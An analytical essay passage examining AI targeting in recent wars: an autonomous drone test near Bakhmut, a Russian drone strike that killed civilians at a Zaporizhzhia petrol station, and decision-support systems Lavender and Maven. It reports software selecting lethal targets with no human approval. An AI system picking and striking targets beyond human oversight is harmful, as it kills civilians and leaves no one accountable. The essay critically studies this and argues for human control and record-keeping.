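The commander used judgement in choosing the field and the moment to launch, and after that there was nothing left for a person to decide. If everyone in the field was an enemy soldier who was still fighting, almost any munition that found people would have hit a lawful target. But a weapon that kills everyone in the area would also have killed a farmer crossing the field or a wounded soldier lying in it.

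The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the software distinguishes targets. It may show that drones can find and kill people in a place where everyone is presumed to be an enemy. To learn whether the drones can distinguish a fighter from a medic, testers would have to present both, preferably using dummies on a range.

The evidence comes largely from people who have a stake in how it is received. A drone maker gains from a reputation for lethal products, and armies at war seldom publish their failed tests. Other Ukrainian companies describe a more cautious practice. Livingstone (2026) interviewed the drone firm Aero Center and other Ukrainian companies for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a few weeks after the Minab strike. All of them said they left the final decision to an operator, and Aero Center said it did so to prevent civilian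 deaths. These companies also have a reputation to protect. Their statements describe their own products, so the statements do not contradict the report of the test.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the second attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times reported the case in August, and two opinion pieces retell it, one by Castellanos-Jankiewicz and one from Help Net Security, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026).

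The drone looked like a small model aeroplane. Ukrainian investigators and other experts examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to recognising images, but no parts for remote piloting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone or approving its target at the end of its flight.

The retellings differ about what the operators had ordered. According to Help Net Security, they sent the drone to the area, where the AI reportedly selected the object to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Both can be true if the operators chose the place and the type of target and the software picked out the tank. But if they chose only the area, they left much more of the choice to the software and knew much less about what they were attacking.

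The cause of death may not have been a recognition error. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Even a drone that recognises every propane tank can hit a building, so the commander would have needed test results on how reliably it avoided buildings as well as how often it found the right target.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the attack to argue that the law has a gap. International criminal law requires intent, and the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The general worry is reasonable, but Zaporizhzhia is a weak example of the gap. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can foresee that civilians may be there, whatever software the drone carries. The ICRC's proposed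 limits would have ruled out the mission for that reason alone.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also says that after a jammed mission it becomes impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia still learned a good deal from the wreckage, including what type of computer the drone carried and that it had no radio link. It is harder to determine from wreckage what the people who launched the drone knew about the petrol station and how much civilian harm they were willing to accept.

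### The commanders' choices compared

| | Gaza: Lavender | Iran: Maven | Bakhmut test | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Decision support | Decision support | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
| Who settled on the particular target | An officer, from a recommendation | Reportedly an officer, from a recommendation | Software | Reportedly software |
| Time a person had for it | About 20 seconds by officers' accounts, which others dispute | Unpublished | None | None |
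| What people set beforehand | Score threshold and limit on civilian deaths | Target list, pace and checks on old data | Area and moment | Area, and perhaps fuel tanks as the target |
| Main dispute | Whether hurried operators or command's rules explain the strikes | Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike | How well the software distinguishes targets | What exactly the operators ordered |

Of the choices a commander makes before launch, the choice of area mattered most in Ukraine. The two drones probably differed far less in their software than a front-line field and a city petrol station differ in who is likely to be there. In Gaza, the corresponding choice was the threshold, which determined how many non-fighters would be put on the list.

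The Minab case shows that commanders also decide how old their information may be, a choice that lists of their powers tend to leave out. A commander using a munition over a road worries about traffic that has changed in the past hour. The building in Minab was a school that had stopped being part of the base at least nine years earlier, so limiting the weapon's flight time would not have helped. Checking the building's current use would have been easier than checking traffic on a road, because a school stays in one place and children arrive on most mornings.

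*Autonomous Systems and Human Control* (Mircheska, 2026) argues for human control over the whole process, much as Trabucco does, but it uses conceptual cases and no evidence from combat. The reports from Gaza and Minab support the argument on data and thresholds, but they concern decision-support systems, so they can't show how a commander would judge the limits of a weapon that needs no approval.

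### What press reports cannot show

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson that cites Reuters. One of those strikes seems to have hit a school in Minab. If 1% of them had hit the wrong place, there would have been about 135 such mistakes. Journalists would probably have heard about those that killed many people and missed those that destroyed an empty warehouse. The Minab strike is therefore consistent with both a very low error rate and a rather high one.

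Refused recommendations are just as hard to observe. Suppose two headquarters each carry out 1,000 strikes, but one approved all 1,000 recommendations it received and the other rejected 500 out of 1,500. An outside observer could not tell them apart, though only the second has shown that its officers reject some recommendations. Even knowing how many each rejected would not be enough to judge them, because the second might have rejected the wrong 500.

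The reports also leave out uneventful uses. Help Net Security writes that both Russia and Ukraine now use autonomous weapons, while Ars Technica described the Bakhmut attack as a one-time test. Nobody can say whether Zaporizhzhia was typical without knowing how many such drones have flown, how many found no target and how many hit what their commander intended.

The people who do speak have reasons to emphasise some things over others. Officers who talked about Lavender were troubled by what they had done or seen. Officials who attributed Minab to ordinary human error belonged to a government that had just made Maven a permanent programme. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia work for a country under attack. They may all be right, but readers can seldom check their accounts against a record.

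Armies could record each recommendation, the time an officer spent on it, the decision and the reason for it, and what a later inspection found at the site. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.
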